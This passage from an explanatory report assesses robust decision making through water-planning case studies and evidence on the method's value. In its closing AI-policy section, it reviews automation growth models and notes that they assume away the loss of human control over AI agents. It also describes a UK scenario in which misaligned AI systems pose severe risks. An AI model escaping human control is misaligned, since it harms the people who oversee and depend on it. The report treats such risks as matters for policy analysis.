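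The review rule accounted for most of the improvement, since the extra recycling and storage that the agency also chose removed only about five more failures. However, the simulated agency acts whenever the supply gap passes the threshold, while a real one may be short of money that year or wait a decade for permits. The early investments may therefore be more useful than the simulation shows, because they would be in place even if later managers acted slowly.

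The analysts had no good cost figures for the alternatives, so they ranked them by how hard each would be to carry out. The agency could see how many failures each step would prevent, but not whether preventing them was worth the money.

Lempert and colleagues report that the analysis helped win support for the plan even from ratepayers who doubted climate change. This is plausible, since a sceptic can accept that a plan would fail in a drier climate without accepting that the climate will get drier. However, the claim comes from RAND, which did the analysis.

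### Fourteen projects or ten in Lima

Lima has nearly 10 million people and about 6 millimetres of rain a year. Its water utility, SEDAPAL, had a master plan of 12 projects to build by 2040 and was considering two more, for a total of $2.7 billion. In *Robust Decision-Making in the Water Sector*, Kalra, Groves and colleagues (2015) tested these projects with the utility's staff. The utility's standard was to meet at least 90 percent of demand 90 percent of the time, which the existing system only just passed, at 90.4 percent.

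The analysts drew 300 combinations of future demand and river flow. Demand ranged from 730 to 1,790 million cubic metres a year, compared with 855 million at the time and a forecast of 1,125 million for 2040. Nobody had local climate projections for the rivers or a model that turned rainfall into flow, so the analysts scaled past flows by between −60 and +90 percent, the range of rainfall changes in global climate models. They ran every combination twice, with and without three projects that the utility expected to have trouble building.

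If all the projects are feasible, the results are as follows:

| Projects built | Cost | Result |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | Fails whenever demand exceeds about 920 million cubic metres, whatever the rivers do |
| Six | $1.24 billion | Meets the standard at about the forecast demand if rivers flow as they have in the past |
| Ten | $1.83 billion | Also succeeds in a few futures with higher demand or lower flow |
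| Thirteen, all that can be built together | $2.48 billion | Succeeds in no more futures than the ten |

The last three projects add nothing. Two serve northern Lima, which the ten projects already supply fully in every future. The third is a reservoir on the river that also feeds the city's main treatment plant, and it reduces the total supply in dry futures. A planner who only added up the projects' designed outputs would have missed this.

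The analysts found the best sets of projects by running an optimiser separately in each future. With three-quarters of the full budget and every project feasible, the optimiser proposed only five of the more than 16,000 possible combinations. One of the five succeeded in every future in which any of the others did. That set would have ranked first or joint first by number of successes, however the futures were weighted, so the utility didn't have to choose between robustness criteria.

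The feasibility of projects mattered as much as climate. Two of the difficult projects, a water transfer from the Cañete river and an enlarged tunnel with a new treatment plant, were critical. Without them, the city generally meets the standard only if demand stays below the forecast, and raising the budget from half to the full amount would let it meet the standard in just one more of the 300 futures. Kalra and colleagues advise the utility to work early on the obstacles to these two projects, and to invest in efficiency and demand management if it cannot overcome them.

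The final strategy starts with three projects that appear in all the recommended sets, at a cost of $794 million. Later steps depend first on whether the difficult projects prove feasible, and then on how demand and river flow change. The analysts plotted demand against dry-season flow to show which conditions suit each set. For each set, they drew the smallest polygon that enclosed all the conditions in which it succeeded. A polygon can follow a slanted boundary better than a box can, but these polygons still include some conditions in which the set failed.

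Kalra and colleagues call the first three projects "no-regret", which is too strong. They are safe choices among the 14 projects, but the existing system is reliable without them in some futures where demand stays below 920 million cubic metres. In those futures, the city could regret spending $794 million, nearly all of it on one reservoir scheme. Even with the lowest official population forecast, keeping total demand below that level would require demand per resident to fall by about 11 percent. Demand management might achieve this, but the utility was studying it separately and asked the analysts to concentrate on the supply projects.

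The utility's regulator approved the master plan in mid-2015, along with tariffs for the next five years. Kalra and colleagues say their analysis helped win that approval, showed the utility that it could save more than $600 million, and turned its attention towards managing demand. They wrote before most of the construction could have happened, so their account cannot show which projects the utility later built or dropped. The utility later took part in similar work for the World Bank's *Preparing for Future Droughts in Lima, Peru* (2019), which tests the utility's drought plan against a range of possible droughts and proposes additions.

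### Flood works in Ho Chi Minh City

Ho Chi Minh City planned its flood defences in the late 1990s around best estimates of climate and growth. The plans included 6,000 kilometres of canals and pipes and 172 kilometres of dikes and river barriers. Over the following decade, the number of rainstorms of more than 100 millimetres tripled, and more people settled in low-lying areas than the planners had expected.

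In *Ensuring Robust Flood Risk Management in Ho Chi Minh City* (Lempert, Kalra and colleagues, 2013), RAND and its partners tested the nearly finished flood-control works in one canal district. They combined the city's storm-water model with data on where people lived and how badly floods would affect them. The works counted as a success if flooding affected fewer poor people and fewer better-off people than before construction. They met this standard in only 36 of 1,000 futures. In about a fifth of the futures, they reduced the risk for the better off but not for the poor.

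Because there were so few successes, the analysts looked for the conditions of success instead of failure. They report four: rainfall intensity rises by less than 6 percent, the Saigon River rises by less than 45 centimetres, the city has fewer than 18 million people, and its poverty rate is below 23 percent. The population and poverty conditions each exclude only about the top tenth of their range, so the analysts set them aside and focused on rainfall and the river's rise.

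They then compared the two limits with scientific projections. By mid-century, rainfall intensity in the region could rise by 20 percent on a middle estimate and 35 percent on a high one, and rising seas and sinking land could plausibly lift the river by 75 centimetres. They concluded that the works were not robust enough.

The 6 percent limit is much less firm than this comparison suggests, because the reported box describes only some of the conditions in which the works succeed and does not mark where they begin to fail. The works also succeed in the study's best-estimate future, which lies outside the box, with rainfall intensity rising by 20 percent and the river by 30 centimetres. According to a footnote, the analysts needed three boxes to describe the successes, each with fairly low coverage and density, and the main text gives only the best one. If the 1,000 futures were spread evenly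 over their ranges, this box would contain about 18 of them, so it could hold at most half of the 36 successes.

The success rate is also low partly because the tested rainfall increases ran up to 60 percent, and about two-fifths of that range lies above the high projection. The case for doing more than building drains and dikes still looks sound, since rainfall and settlement had both already exceeded the original forecasts. But an official who treated 6 percent as a tipping point would be relying on a weak box.

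The analysts tested ten strategies. Four measures could supplement the works: managing groundwater (heavy pumping makes the land sink), capturing rainwater, raising single-storey buildings and relocating people from the most exposed areas. These are the reported limits for three of the strategies, with the same caution about the boxes:

| Strategy | Rise in rainfall intensity | Rise in the Saigon River |
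|---|---|---|
| Works alone | 6% | 45 cm |
| Works, groundwater management and rainwater capture | 14% | 85 cm |
| Works and all four measures | About 35% | 100 cm, the highest tested |

Workshop participants warned that relocation would be very hard to carry out. Managing groundwater and capturing rainwater together offered nearly as much protection. The city could start with those two measures, then raise buildings or move people after ten years if the risk to both groups was on course to exceed its earlier level. Lempert and colleagues found that an adaptive plan was almost as robust as doing everything at once. They say it could cost less, but, as in the Inland Empire, they lacked the cost data to show by how much.

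The study was a demonstration, and its effect on the city's plans is unknown. The flood agency was already preparing a wider strategy with a new model from two engineering organisations. As a next step, Lempert and colleagues proposed testing that strategy in the same way.

### When waiting is the answer

At the Port of Los Angeles, the analysis mostly supported spending nothing extra for now on hardening container terminals against extreme floods. The terminals' edges stand about 3.7 metres above mean sea level, and high-voltage cables run underneath at 2.8 metres. Hardening a terminal costs least during a major upgrade, so the port had to decide whether to do it at the next upgrade or later.

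Where the evidence supported a probability distribution for an uncertain factor, Sriver and colleagues put the distribution into the cost-benefit calculation. They treated the other factors, including how long a terminal would last and how storm surges might change, as deeply uncertain and varied them across 500 futures. Each of the 500 results is therefore an average over the well-understood risks. Treating a well-understood factor as deeply uncertain wastes computing time, but assigning a probability distribution to a deeply uncertain one can leave the port with a plan that fails under conditions nobody tested.

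Sea-level rise shows why the distinction is needed. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change gave a likely range of 0.52 to 0.98 metres by 2100 under high emissions, with roughly a one-in-three chance of a result outside it. Port planners worried about extremes most need to know about the results outside that range.

Early hardening of the cables under the terminals paid off in a scenario with three conditions: the terminal had to last more than 50 years, daily sea-level extremes had to grow substantially, and any extreme rise in sea level had to be large and early enough. The first condition alone is hard to meet. The port built its first container terminals in the 1960s and overhauled them in the 1980s, when ships outgrew them.

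In the 2012 version of the study, Lempert, Sriver and Keller found that early hardening deserved serious consideration at only one of four facilities. At the other three, it would have to cost 5 to 250 times less than estimated. If the benefit is roughly proportional to the chance of the damaging scenario, that chance would have to be 250 times greater to change the conclusion at the top of this range, which is a larger difference than in any ordinary dispute about sea levels. A factor of five leaves less room for error and would be worth checking again before each upgrade.

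A conventional analysis, which combined all the evidence into a single set of probabilities, led to similar recommendations. For the port, the benefit of robust decision making was that it separated firm evidence from guesses about ice sheets and future ships.

The port has since produced a *Sea Level Rise Adaptation Study* (2018). *Port of Los Angeles’ Resiliency in Capital Improvement Projects* (2022) describes how the port addresses sea-level rise when investing in new infrastructure, to avoid costly changes later. This policy is consistent with hardening during construction, when it is cheapest, but it is unclear whether the earlier analysis influenced it. Port staff supplied data and comments for that analysis, but Sriver and colleagues call it an idealised case study.

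### Repeated use and recent work

The Metropolitan Water District of Southern California, the wholesaler that supplies the Inland Empire's imported water, has used methods of this kind repeatedly. According to RAND's *Metropolitan Water District of Southern California Case Study*, the district has stress-tested its long-term plans against climate change and other uncertainties since 2010. It also paid for a robust decision making analysis of its 2015 plan. RAND finished the analysis in early 2020 and used it to outline a system for monitoring when the plan needed to change. The district presumably paid for further work because it found the earlier work useful, which is better evidence of the methods' value than a favourable report from the analysts.

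Smaller agencies can face the same problem as the Inland Empire. RAND's *Addressing Climate Change in Local Water Agency Plans* tested the long-term plan of the El Dorado Irrigation District in the foothills of the Sierra Nevada. The system was highly reliable if the historical climate continued and the planned new supplies arrived, but it became vulnerable when the analysts varied those two assumptions. More efficient water use in towns and more surface storage removed some of the vulnerabilities, and the district could decide how much to add based on how likely it thought the bad conditions were.

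In *Supporting Climate-Related Decisions Under Uncertainty*, Lempert (2025) applies the method outside water planning, looking for a robust mix of carbon taxes and technology subsidies. Robalino and Lempert studied the same choice 25 years earlier. Like the earlier study, the new chapter is a demonstration, not a plan that a government has adopted. Water agencies have gone further, most recently with the 2026 decision on the Colorado. One likely reason is that a utility can adopt its own supply plan, while a climate policy needs agreement from legislatures and often from other countries.

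### What the successful cases share

In the Inland Empire and Lima, agencies used the results to choose or reorder their investments. The analyses for Ho Chi Minh City and the port were equally serious but have no clear link to a later decision.

| Case | Simulation model | Choice facing the agency | Standard of success | Contact with the agency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inland Empire | New WEAP model | How to revise its long-range plan | Total cost less than 20% above the best estimate | Workshops with managers and constituents |
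| Lima | New WEAP model, the utility's first | Which of 14 projects to build, and when | 90% of demand met 90% of the time | Staff on the team for over a year, with weekly calls |
| Ho Chi Minh City | The city's storm-water model, with additions | What to add to nearly finished works | Risk below its earlier level for both groups | Two main meetings, with calls between them |
| Port of Los Angeles | A cost-benefit calculation | Whether to harden at the next upgrade | Benefits exceed costs | A series of meetings with technical staff |

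All four had measurable goals, so a clear standard is probably necessary, but it does not ensure that anyone acts on the results. The same is true of a model that the agency trusts. A new model can also earn that trust. Lima's was new, and Kalra and colleagues attribute the staff's confidence in its results to their part in building it. The model ran in five minutes, and the team could run up to a hundred cases at once on rented computers, so a question raised in one workshop could be answered by the next.

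The cases differ most clearly in what the agency could still decide. A regulator was reviewing the Lima utility's plan and the utility had not yet committed the money, so a finding that three projects added nothing was worth hundreds of millions of dollars. In Ho Chi Minh City, the works under test were almost complete, so the analysis could only recommend additions, some of which, such as relocation, were politically difficult. Four cases are too few to prove that this explains the different outcomes, and analysts are more likely to publish work with agencies that welcomed it.

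Time for a second round of analysis also mattered. The Inland Empire's adaptive plan and Lima's smaller sets of projects both came from reworking a plan after the first tests exposed its weaknesses. In Lima, Kalra and colleagues began with robust decision making alone and borrowed from two related methods midway, which their contract allowed. They note that many agencies instead ask consultants to specify a detailed method before meeting the people who will use the results. An agency commissioning such an analysis would do better to specify the decision and the deadline, and to set aside part of the budget for questions that come up after the first results.

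## Evidence on whether the method improves decisions

The water agencies in Lima and the Inland Empire acted on the results of robust decision making, but they might have decided just as well without it. The claim that the method improves decisions can mean that people understand its scenarios, that they choose differently after using it, or that their plans turn out better. Researchers have tested understanding and choice in a handful of experiments and workshops, but there is almost no direct evidence on how the plans turn out.

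Robert Lempert, one of the method's developers, co-authored most of this research, including all three experimental studies below. Independent replications would therefore be valuable, although the studies sometimes produced unwelcome results.

### Whether people understand the scenarios

RAND's analysts held four workshops at the Inland Empire agency for its managers and technical staff, local elected officials and community groups. *Presenting Uncertainty About Climate Change to Water-Resource Managers* (Groves, Knopman and colleagues, 2008) documented the process so that later projects could refine it. The first three workshops compared traditional scenarios, probabilistic forecasts and scenarios discovered from model runs. The traditional scenarios combined one of two climates, slightly wetter or hotter and drier, with the agency either meeting or missing its goals for recycling and groundwater.

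Lempert (2008), in *Long-Term Water Management Under Climate Uncertainty*, summarises how participants rated two of the approaches:

| Statement | Traditional scenarios | Discovered scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| Provides results that can be used in planning | Agree somewhat | Agree strongly |
| Provides information on how to improve the plan | Agree somewhat | Agree somewhat |
| Is easy to explain to decision-makers | Agree somewhat | Disagree strongly |

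The last row is awkward for the method, since analysts accept less accurate boxes to make them easier to explain. The simple grid also gave the agency much of what it needed. It showed that in a hotter, drier climate, missing the goals would raise the share of years with shortages from 19 to 42 percent. The discovered scenarios did more to start a discussion of adaptive strategies. But the evidence comes from one agency, and the people presenting the three approaches had developed one of them.

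Parker, Srinivasan and colleagues (2015) found a similar result in interviews with experts, reported in *Evaluating simulation-derived scenarios for effective decision support*. The experts considered traditional scenarios easier to understand and most useful for deciding what a study should cover. They thought discovered scenarios held more relevant information and were more useful for weighing trade-offs and making choices. An agency could reasonably use a few traditional scenarios, written as stories, to open the discussion and discovered scenarios to compare plans.

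The same study included two experiments on rotated boxes, which put limits on weighted sums of inputs. Users preferred rotated boxes for their greater accuracy and simplicity, but mainly when the combined inputs were similar in kind. This supports adding extra demand to lost supply in Alder Valley, where both are volumes of water, and counts against using a weighted sum of rainfall and interest rates.

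People who prefer a box may still misread it. Maven's Notebook's *Considering the Role of Individual Cognition When Using Scenarios* (2023) reports a talk in which the RAND behavioural scientist Andrew Parker warns about the conjunction fallacy. A hot, urbanised future can feel more likely than a hot future, although every hot, urbanised future is also a hot one. PRIM's boxes are conjunctions too. If three independent conditions each have an even chance, all three will hold only one time in eight, but a well-told story about them may make the combination more believable.

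### Whether people choose differently

The best evidence on choice comes from *Testing the Scenario Hypothesis* (Gong, Lempert and colleagues, 2017). Participants were asked to recommend a strategy for managing a fishery that served both economic and environmental goals. They used a computer dashboard to explore many futures and combine policies. According to Maven's Notebook, there were 79 possible combinations. The researchers had identified 18 with relatively high expected value, and 5 of those 18 also did well over a wide range of futures.

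The researchers randomly assigned each participant to a display built around scenarios or one built around forecasts. Only the forecast display gave likelihoods. Both groups explored the options similarly and were equally likely to find a policy with high expected value. The scenario group chose the robust strategies significantly more often, largely because they paid more attention to the worst futures. The forecast group were more likely to say that they tended to picture a single future and plan for it.

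Because participants were randomly assigned, it is reasonable to attribute the difference to the display. As far as these results show, the scenario group also gave up little or no expected value. But the experiment compared two displays rather than testing a full analysis, which includes rounds of redesign and negotiation. Whether the scenario group chose better also depends on how much a person cares about bad futures, and someone who cares only about expected value would see no improvement.

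Budescu, Broomell and colleagues (2014) studied a simpler problem in *Aided and unaided decisions with imprecise probabilities in the domain of losses*. Their subjects chose between actions whose losses depended on drawing balls from an urn whose contents they only partly knew. As an invented example, suppose 10 to 50 of an urn's 100 balls are red and drawing a red one costs $100. The expected loss is between $10 and $50, so a person who pays $45 to avoid the draw pays $15 more than the midpoint. In the experiments, subjects consistently preferred the safe action even when it was expensive, and the preference grew as the range of possible probabilities widened.

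Some subjects used one of two decision aids. One calculated the expected value of each action from the subject's own probability distributions. The other showed how the expected values varied across the range of plausible probabilities, which is closer to robust decision making. Both aids made subjects less likely to avoid vague odds.

It is debatable whether weakening people's aversion to unknown probabilities helps them. Berger and Bosetti found this aversion among policymakers at the 2015 Paris climate conference, and those with more quantitative skill were no less averse. They argue that the aversion need not be irrational. If a minister really prefers known odds, an aid that weakens this preference changes the decision without clearly improving it.

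Outside the laboratory, the fourth Inland Empire workshop measured changes in participants' opinions. Afterwards, Lempert reports, 35 percent said the consequences of bad climate change now appeared more serious, 40 percent thought bad outcomes for the agency were more likely than they had believed, and 75 percent had become more confident that its planners could manage the effects. Support for investing early in water efficiency also rose.

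The 40 percent figure may be a warning sign, because participants may have read the count of failures as odds. RAND's *Identifying and Reducing Climate-Change Vulnerabilities in Water-Management Plans* (2008) explains that the analysts ran only futures in which precipitation declined, so the count does not measure how likely a drier climate is. Participants may instead have learned, correctly, that a modest decline would hurt the agency more than they had assumed. The survey could not distinguish between these two explanations.

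### Whether the plans turn out better

A direct test would need a comparison group and many years of follow-up. Suppose the method reduced the share of water plans that fail within 30 years from 30 to 20 percent, a large improvement. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting that reduction at the 5 percent significance level, researchers would have to randomly assign nearly 300 agencies to the method and nearly 300 to ordinary planning, then wait 30 years. One agency's experience proves little, because the weather can make a good plan fail or a careless one succeed.

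There are far fewer existing cases than those numbers require. Bonjean Stanton and Roelich (2021), in *Decision making under deep uncertainties*, ran 26 searches that returned 2,053 documents, including duplicates, and selected 37 infrastructure case studies across robust decision making and four related methods. They conclude that the methods are effective at developing plans for a range of deep uncertainties. This conclusion is about producing plans, and most of the futures the plans are meant to survive have not happened yet.

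Analysts also write many of the case reports about their own work. RAND states that its analysis "has proved very helpful" to the Inland Empire agency, partly because the agency could show partners and stakeholders the benefits of actions already in its plan. This is a real use, but an agency can value an analysis because it supports what the agency already wanted to do. The accounts also differ on what changed. Lempert credits the analysis with helping the agency decide on more near-term efficiency investments, while in later accounts, it chose extra recycling and storage. Both may be true, but an outside evaluator would have tried to resolve the difference.

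Parker explains that even short experiments are rare because few people make decisions of this kind, their time is expensive, and the tasks are hard to reproduce in a laboratory. Steinmann and colleagues point out that evaluations of the scenarios themselves are also scarce.

Researchers could get a partial answer much sooner by giving several teams the same planning problem, randomly choosing which teams use the method, and having outsiders score the plans in a model that no team had seen. The scores would show whether the method produces plans that still perform well under someone else's assumptions, but not whether a real agency would carry them out.

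### Whether a Bayesian analysis would do as well

A Bayesian analyst works in predict-then-act order, starting with a best judgement of the probabilities and updating it as evidence arrives. A careful analyst also varies the probabilities to see whether the recommendation changes, which raises the question of what robust decision making adds.

In the example with plans A, B and C, a Bayesian who varied the probability p of future 4 and weighted the other three futures equally would calculate the same break-even probabilities as those found with the method, 0.31 and 0.47.

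Any advantage has to come from knowing which probability to vary. The choice is obvious with four futures but not with nine uncertain inputs, and scenario discovery is a good way to make it. However, a Bayesian can also use scenario discovery, because PRIM works just as well on futures drawn from someone's best-judgement distribution as on evenly spread ones.

Disagreement between the parties is a better argument for the method, but Bayesians have an answer to that too. In robust Bayesian analysis, outlined in lecture slides from NC State (2022), the analyst uses a set of starting distributions. Each action then has a range of expected losses, and a common rule picks the action whose highest expected loss is smallest. Suppose the councillors' estimates of p run from 0.20 to 0.50. The lowest expected values are 5 for A, 6 for B and 5.83 for C, so the rule picks B, the highest of the three.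 If the most pessimistic councillor lowered their estimate from 0.50 to 0.45, C's lowest value would rise to 6.12 and the rule would pick C.

Under this rule, the most pessimistic councillor's estimate determines the plan, and a small change in that estimate changes the plan. Analysts using robust decision making would report the threshold of 0.47 and let the council debate it, which seems preferable when the estimates are little more than guesses. The two approaches differ in how analysts present the result, since some robust decision making studies also use sets of probability distributions.

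Critics can also say that choosing ranges brings probabilities back in, because leaving a future out of the ensemble amounts to giving it no weight. MEDIATION, a European research project on climate adaptation, lists the lack of quantitative probabilities as a potential weakness that can make the analysis more subjective and open to stakeholders' perceptions. The criticism is correct, but a range commits people to much less than a full probability distribution does. People who cannot agree whether a 30 percent fall in rainfall has a 1 or a 10 percent chance may still agree that it is worth testing, and anyone who finds the range too narrow can ask for another run. This defence fails if people treat the share of futures in which a plan fails as a forecast, as some participants in the Inland Empire may have done.

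*The Forecast Trap* (Boettiger, 2022) uses classic examples from fisheries management to show that choosing the model with the most accurate forecasts can sometimes lead to worse outcomes. This is a strong argument against picking one model by its forecasting score and then optimising, but a much weaker one against a Bayesian who keeps several models in use and judges each action by its consequences.

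The experiments are inconclusive. Budescu and colleagues came closest to a direct comparison, and both of their aids reduced subjects' avoidance of vague odds. A cautious rule based only on the worst case predicted subjects' choices well, but so did a model based on subjective expected value, especially when the odds were only slightly vague or subjects had an aid. Likelihoods did not appear to help in the fishery experiment, though it tested a forecast display rather than a full Bayesian analysis.

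For a single decision-maker with defensible probabilities, a Bayesian analysis with good sensitivity tests will probably work as well as robust decision making and be simpler to carry out. At the Port of Los Angeles, the conventional analysis led to recommendations similar to those from robust decision making. The case for robust decision making is stronger when several parties must agree and none will accept another's probabilities.

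### What a study costs, and lighter versions

A formal application is very demanding, as the MEDIATION project also notes, mostly because it requires building a suitable model. The method's developers accept that this often makes a study impractical. Whether a study is worth its price depends on what is at stake. A $500,000 study that could save $100 million by changing the plan is worth commissioning if the chance of that happening is above 0.5 percent. For a town that could save at most $2 million, the chance would have to be above 25 percent.

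Running fewer futures makes the analysis less demanding. RAND used just over 50 in its simplified study for the El Dorado Irrigation District, enough to find that the western part of the district was vulnerable mainly to the loss of new supplies from one project, whatever happened to climate and growth. In the east, the plan could fail even with those supplies if conditions were only slightly drier than the historical record.

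Failures as broad and simple as these show up in a small sample, but narrower ones may not. A small-sample study is therefore better at finding a plan's main weakness than at showing that the plan has no others.

Another option is to do without most of the computing. Wester (2021), in *Robust municipal decision making*, tested a workshop version in three Swedish coastal municipalities that were planning housing in areas exposed to sea-level rise. Each municipality held three one-day workshops:

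1. Officials agreed on a goal and decided how often each part of it could fail. One group accepted flood damage to property once in 100 years, but would accept rescue services being cut off only once in 1,000.
2. Using maps of the affected areas, they identified where the plan would fail and proposed remedies, such as barriers or emptying the ground floors of buildings.
3. They compared sequences of these measures on a pathways map and chose one to study in detail.

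Wester's team held 32 interviews with the 18 officials, before the workshops and three to five months afterwards. Wester concludes that the process dealt with uncertainty and gave the municipalities a clear way to plan adaptively. All the officials interviewed afterwards valued the chance for different departments to discuss a project together, which rarely happened otherwise. They also realised that they should have invited the rescue and social services.

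Without a comparison group, nobody can tell how much of this came from the method, since any well-run meeting between departments that seldom talk might have done the same. Workshop versions of the method rely heavily on group discussion, and Parker notes that people brainstorming together produce fewer ideas than they would separately. He recommends that everyone write down their own ideas before the group discusses the combined list.

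The Swedish version reduced the need for computing but not for expertise. The researchers ran the workshops and prepared the maps, and the municipalities lacked the skills to analyse their own vulnerabilities. Wester expects organisational factors to limit wider use. Bonjean Stanton and Roelich found that the case studies they reviewed largely overlooked these factors, and they warn that organisations are unlikely to adopt a method that does not fit their existing processes and resources. To repeat the exercise for another project, a municipality will need to train someone to run it or keep paying outsiders.

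## Analyses of AI policy that use the method or part of it

Shenk (2026), in *The Quadrillion-Dollar Disagreement on AI and the Economy*, reports that economists and AI researchers expect AI to add anywhere from 0.1 to 30 percentage points to annual economic growth over the next decade. Robust decision making was designed for disputes like this, but published applications to AI policy are rare. The clearest is a RAND study of automation. Other analysts have borrowed some of the method's tools or compared several futures without running a model.

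### Eighty-one ways to steer automation

Sytsma (2025), in *Managing AI's Economic Future*, looked for policies that would keep the economy growing without a steep rise in inequality. His model separates two kinds of automation. Horizontal automation gives machines tasks that people used to do, as when a shop replaces cashiers with self-service tills. Vertical automation improves machines at tasks they already do, as when the shop installs faster tills. The study fits the XLRM table as follows:

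| Element | Entries in the automation study |
|---|---|
| X, uncertainties | Rates of automation; improvements in productivity; how far tasks complement one another |
| L, levers | 81 packages of incentives and disincentives for automation |
| R, relationships | An economic model in which incentives affect automation |
| M, measures | Annual growth in income and in inequality |

The last uncertainty concerns how much tasks complement each other. If a hospital automates diagnosis but still needs nurses for every patient, it can't treat many more people. The more an economy's tasks complement each other in this way, the less it gains from automating one more of them.

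Sytsma simulated the packages across thousands of futures and scored them on regret and robustness. He defines robustness as the probability of achieving the desired outcome across scenarios. The word "probability" could mislead readers, because the score is the share of tested futures in which a package succeeds, a form of the domain criterion.

The best-performing packages all strongly encouraged vertical automation, whichever objective Sytsma used to rank them. This makes the finding more convincing than if it came from a single ranking, because changing the objective can easily change which strategy comes first.

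Some of the good packages strongly encouraged both vertical and horizontal automation, while others encouraged vertical automation and held back horizontal automation. According to Sytsma, the choice between this broad support and the more targeted kind depends mainly on how difficult it is to automate new tasks and how quickly automation spreads without help. Officials who disagree about many of AI's economic effects could therefore focus on these two factors. A government could also use them as signposts, starting with targeted support and reviewing it as evidence comes in. Sytsma suggests targeted support to policymakers who want to at least maintain past growth while managing inequality.

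Several kinds of policy package could produce moderate growth, but far fewer could produce enough growth to change which countries lead the world economy. Even when Sytsma allowed inequality to rise faster, growth on that scale required both particular policies and particular technological conditions, which a government does not control.

The main recommendation would be hard to carry out at present, because a tax office would need better ways to tell the two kinds of automation apart in firms and industries before it could subsidise one and discourage the other. For example, if a company upgrades a customer-service chatbot so that it answers faster and also handles complaints that staff used to deal with, the upgrade is vertical automation for the old questions and horizontal automation for the complaints. Sytsma calls for research into better ways to make the distinction.

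A more serious limitation is that the uncertainties Sytsma lists and the outcomes are all economic, and none represents misuse of AI, accidents or a loss of human control. Vertical automation includes making existing AI systems more capable, which is what worries people who fear losing control of them. The policy that looks most robust for income and inequality could therefore be fragile in ways these measures would not reveal.

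### Tools, agents and the assumption of safety

In October 2025 RAND published a second study by the same economist, *Quantifying AI's Economic Potential* (Sytsma, 2025), which compared two extreme worlds from 2025 to 2045. In Tool World, AI only helps people work. In Agent World, AI systems can replace workers and researchers and can copy themselves.

Both worlds use a standard growth model in which output depends on capital, technology and labour. In Agent World, output is

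Y = K^α [A(H + ωN)]^(1−α),

where K is physical capital, A is the level of technology, H is the number of human workers and N is the number of AI agents. Each agent does the work of ω humans, and α is capital's share of output, set at 0.35. The number of agents is N = χC, where C is the stock of computing hardware and χ is the number of agents that one unit of hardware can support. Tool World has no ωN term, so its workforce grows only as fast as the population. AI also speeds up research in both worlds, but only agents can do research without people.

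Sytsma simulated both worlds 1,000 times, using Latin hypercube sampling to draw the uncertain inputs. The baseline in the table is the same economy without AI.

| World | Mean annual growth | Median annual growth | Mean size of the economy in 2045 (baseline = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 1.8% | 1.8% | 1.00 |
| Tool World | 2.0% | 2.0% | 1.03 |
| Agent World | 5.8% | 4.6% | 3.68 |

On average, the agent economy ends up about 3.6 times as large as the tool economy. A few explosive runs account for much of this difference. At the median growth rates, the agent economy would be only about 1.65 times as large. Sytsma says that the agent economy's faster growth is unsurprising, because the model ties economic growth to population growth only in Tool World.

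The study also includes a small vulnerability analysis. Agent World grew more slowly than Tool World in about 20 runs, or roughly 2 percent. To find out why, Sytsma used a random forest, which combines many decision trees, and measured how much its predictions worsened when he shuffled each input. The most important input was χ, but investment in computing and the agents' research productivity also mattered. Agents did worse than tools only when they were inefficient and had too little computing power.

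This ranking shows which inputs matter but, unlike a PRIM box, does not give limits on them. With only 20 failures, any limits would be unreliable. The 2 percent figure also depends on how the analyst samples χ between 0.00001 and 0.01, and nobody has data that would settle which way is right. About 90 percent of the draws are above 0.001 if they are spread evenly over that range, but only a third are if they are spread evenly on a logarithmic scale, and many more futures then have few agents.

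Sytsma assumes throughout that researchers have solved the problems of safety and control, so agents never cause large-scale harm. This excludes the most feared failures from the analysis, and an agency reading it would conclude that its main concern should be a shortage of computing power. Suppose an analyst added an input for whether people keep control of the agents, set it to "no" in 100 of the 1,000 futures, independently of the other inputs, and counted every loss of control as a failure. The number of failures would rise from 20 to 118, because two futures would have both problems. Loss of control would occur in 85 percent of the failures and slow growth in 17 percent.

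The choice of 100 futures is arbitrary and isn't evidence about the odds. A yes-or-no input for loss of control would also produce the unhelpful scenario that agents fail when people lose control of them. To learn anything useful, the analyst would have to model what makes a loss of control more likely, such as deploying agents faster than researchers can test them.

The safety assumption also produces an odd result when Sytsma calculates how much Tool World's safety would have to be worth to make up for its slower growth:

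| Coefficient of relative risk aversion | Safety benefit needed, as a multiple of 2025 GDP |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.8 |
| 1 | 2.5 |
| 2 | 2.2 |
| 5 | 1.7 |
| 10 | 1.2 |

A higher coefficient means a more cautious planner, so the required benefit falls as caution rises. The calculation includes no disasters for the planner to worry about. The main uncertainty is whether agents bring large gains or enormous ones, and a cautious planner gives little extra weight to the enormous ones.

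A reader can still account for the missing risk with the break-even formula, which divides the cost of restricting AI to tools by the loss from the catastrophe this would prevent. If a reader values that loss at 100 years of GDP, the break-even chance is between 1.2 and 2.8 percent. Sytsma discounts future output at 8 percent a year, so output in 2045 counts for about a fifth as much as output today, and he stops counting in 2045. When he lets the growth advantage continue after that date, the cost rises to between 2.4 and 7.7 times GDP, and the break-even chance to between 2.4 and 7.7 percent.

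The same approach can be used to judge delays. At the same discount rate, the median value of being able to copy agents one year earlier is about 60 percent of a year's GDP, so a six-month delay for safety testing would cost about 30 percent of a year's GDP. For the person who considers a catastrophe as bad as losing 100 years of GDP, the delay is worthwhile if it lowers the chance of catastrophe by at least 0.3 percentage points.

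Sytsma states the assumption openly and presents his results as only the benefit side of a cost-benefit analysis. Quoting the 3.6-fold gain without the assumption can mislead readers. The break-even figures also cannot show which conditions would lead to a catastrophe, or whether a policy less drastic than a ban on agents would prevent one.

An assumption can exclude other kinds of failure too. *GATE* (2025) describes an economic model of AI automation with an optional module for uncertainty, in which a simulated planner decides how much to invest without knowing how far automation will go, and learns more over time. The planner considers paths on which automation stalls, but the path that actually occurs always leads to full automation. The module can therefore show how uncertainty reduces investment, but not what happens if a country invests heavily and automation then stalls. To test investment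 policies, an analyst would have to add futures in which that happens.

### Futures written by hand

The British Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026) covers many of the dangers that Sytsma's models leave out. Officials across government can use its five stories about the world in 2030 to test their policies. In the most extreme story, Take-Off, AI outperforms experts at nearly all cognitive tasks, misaligned systems pose severe risks, and developers neglect safety as they race one another.

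The office created its first set of scenarios in 2023 with help from more than 70 experts. The team chose five major uncertainties and defined two extreme outcomes for each, which gave 32 combinations. They eliminated 19 as implausible or incoherent, and the experts voted to keep five of the remaining 13. The 2026 update uses the same approach with six uncertainties, because the team separated job losses from AI adoption.

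Like Sytsma's models, the scenarios separate the government's choices from the uncertainties. They assume that the UK government does not intervene, so that officials can add a policy and consider what would change. The office also declines to estimate how likely each scenario is.

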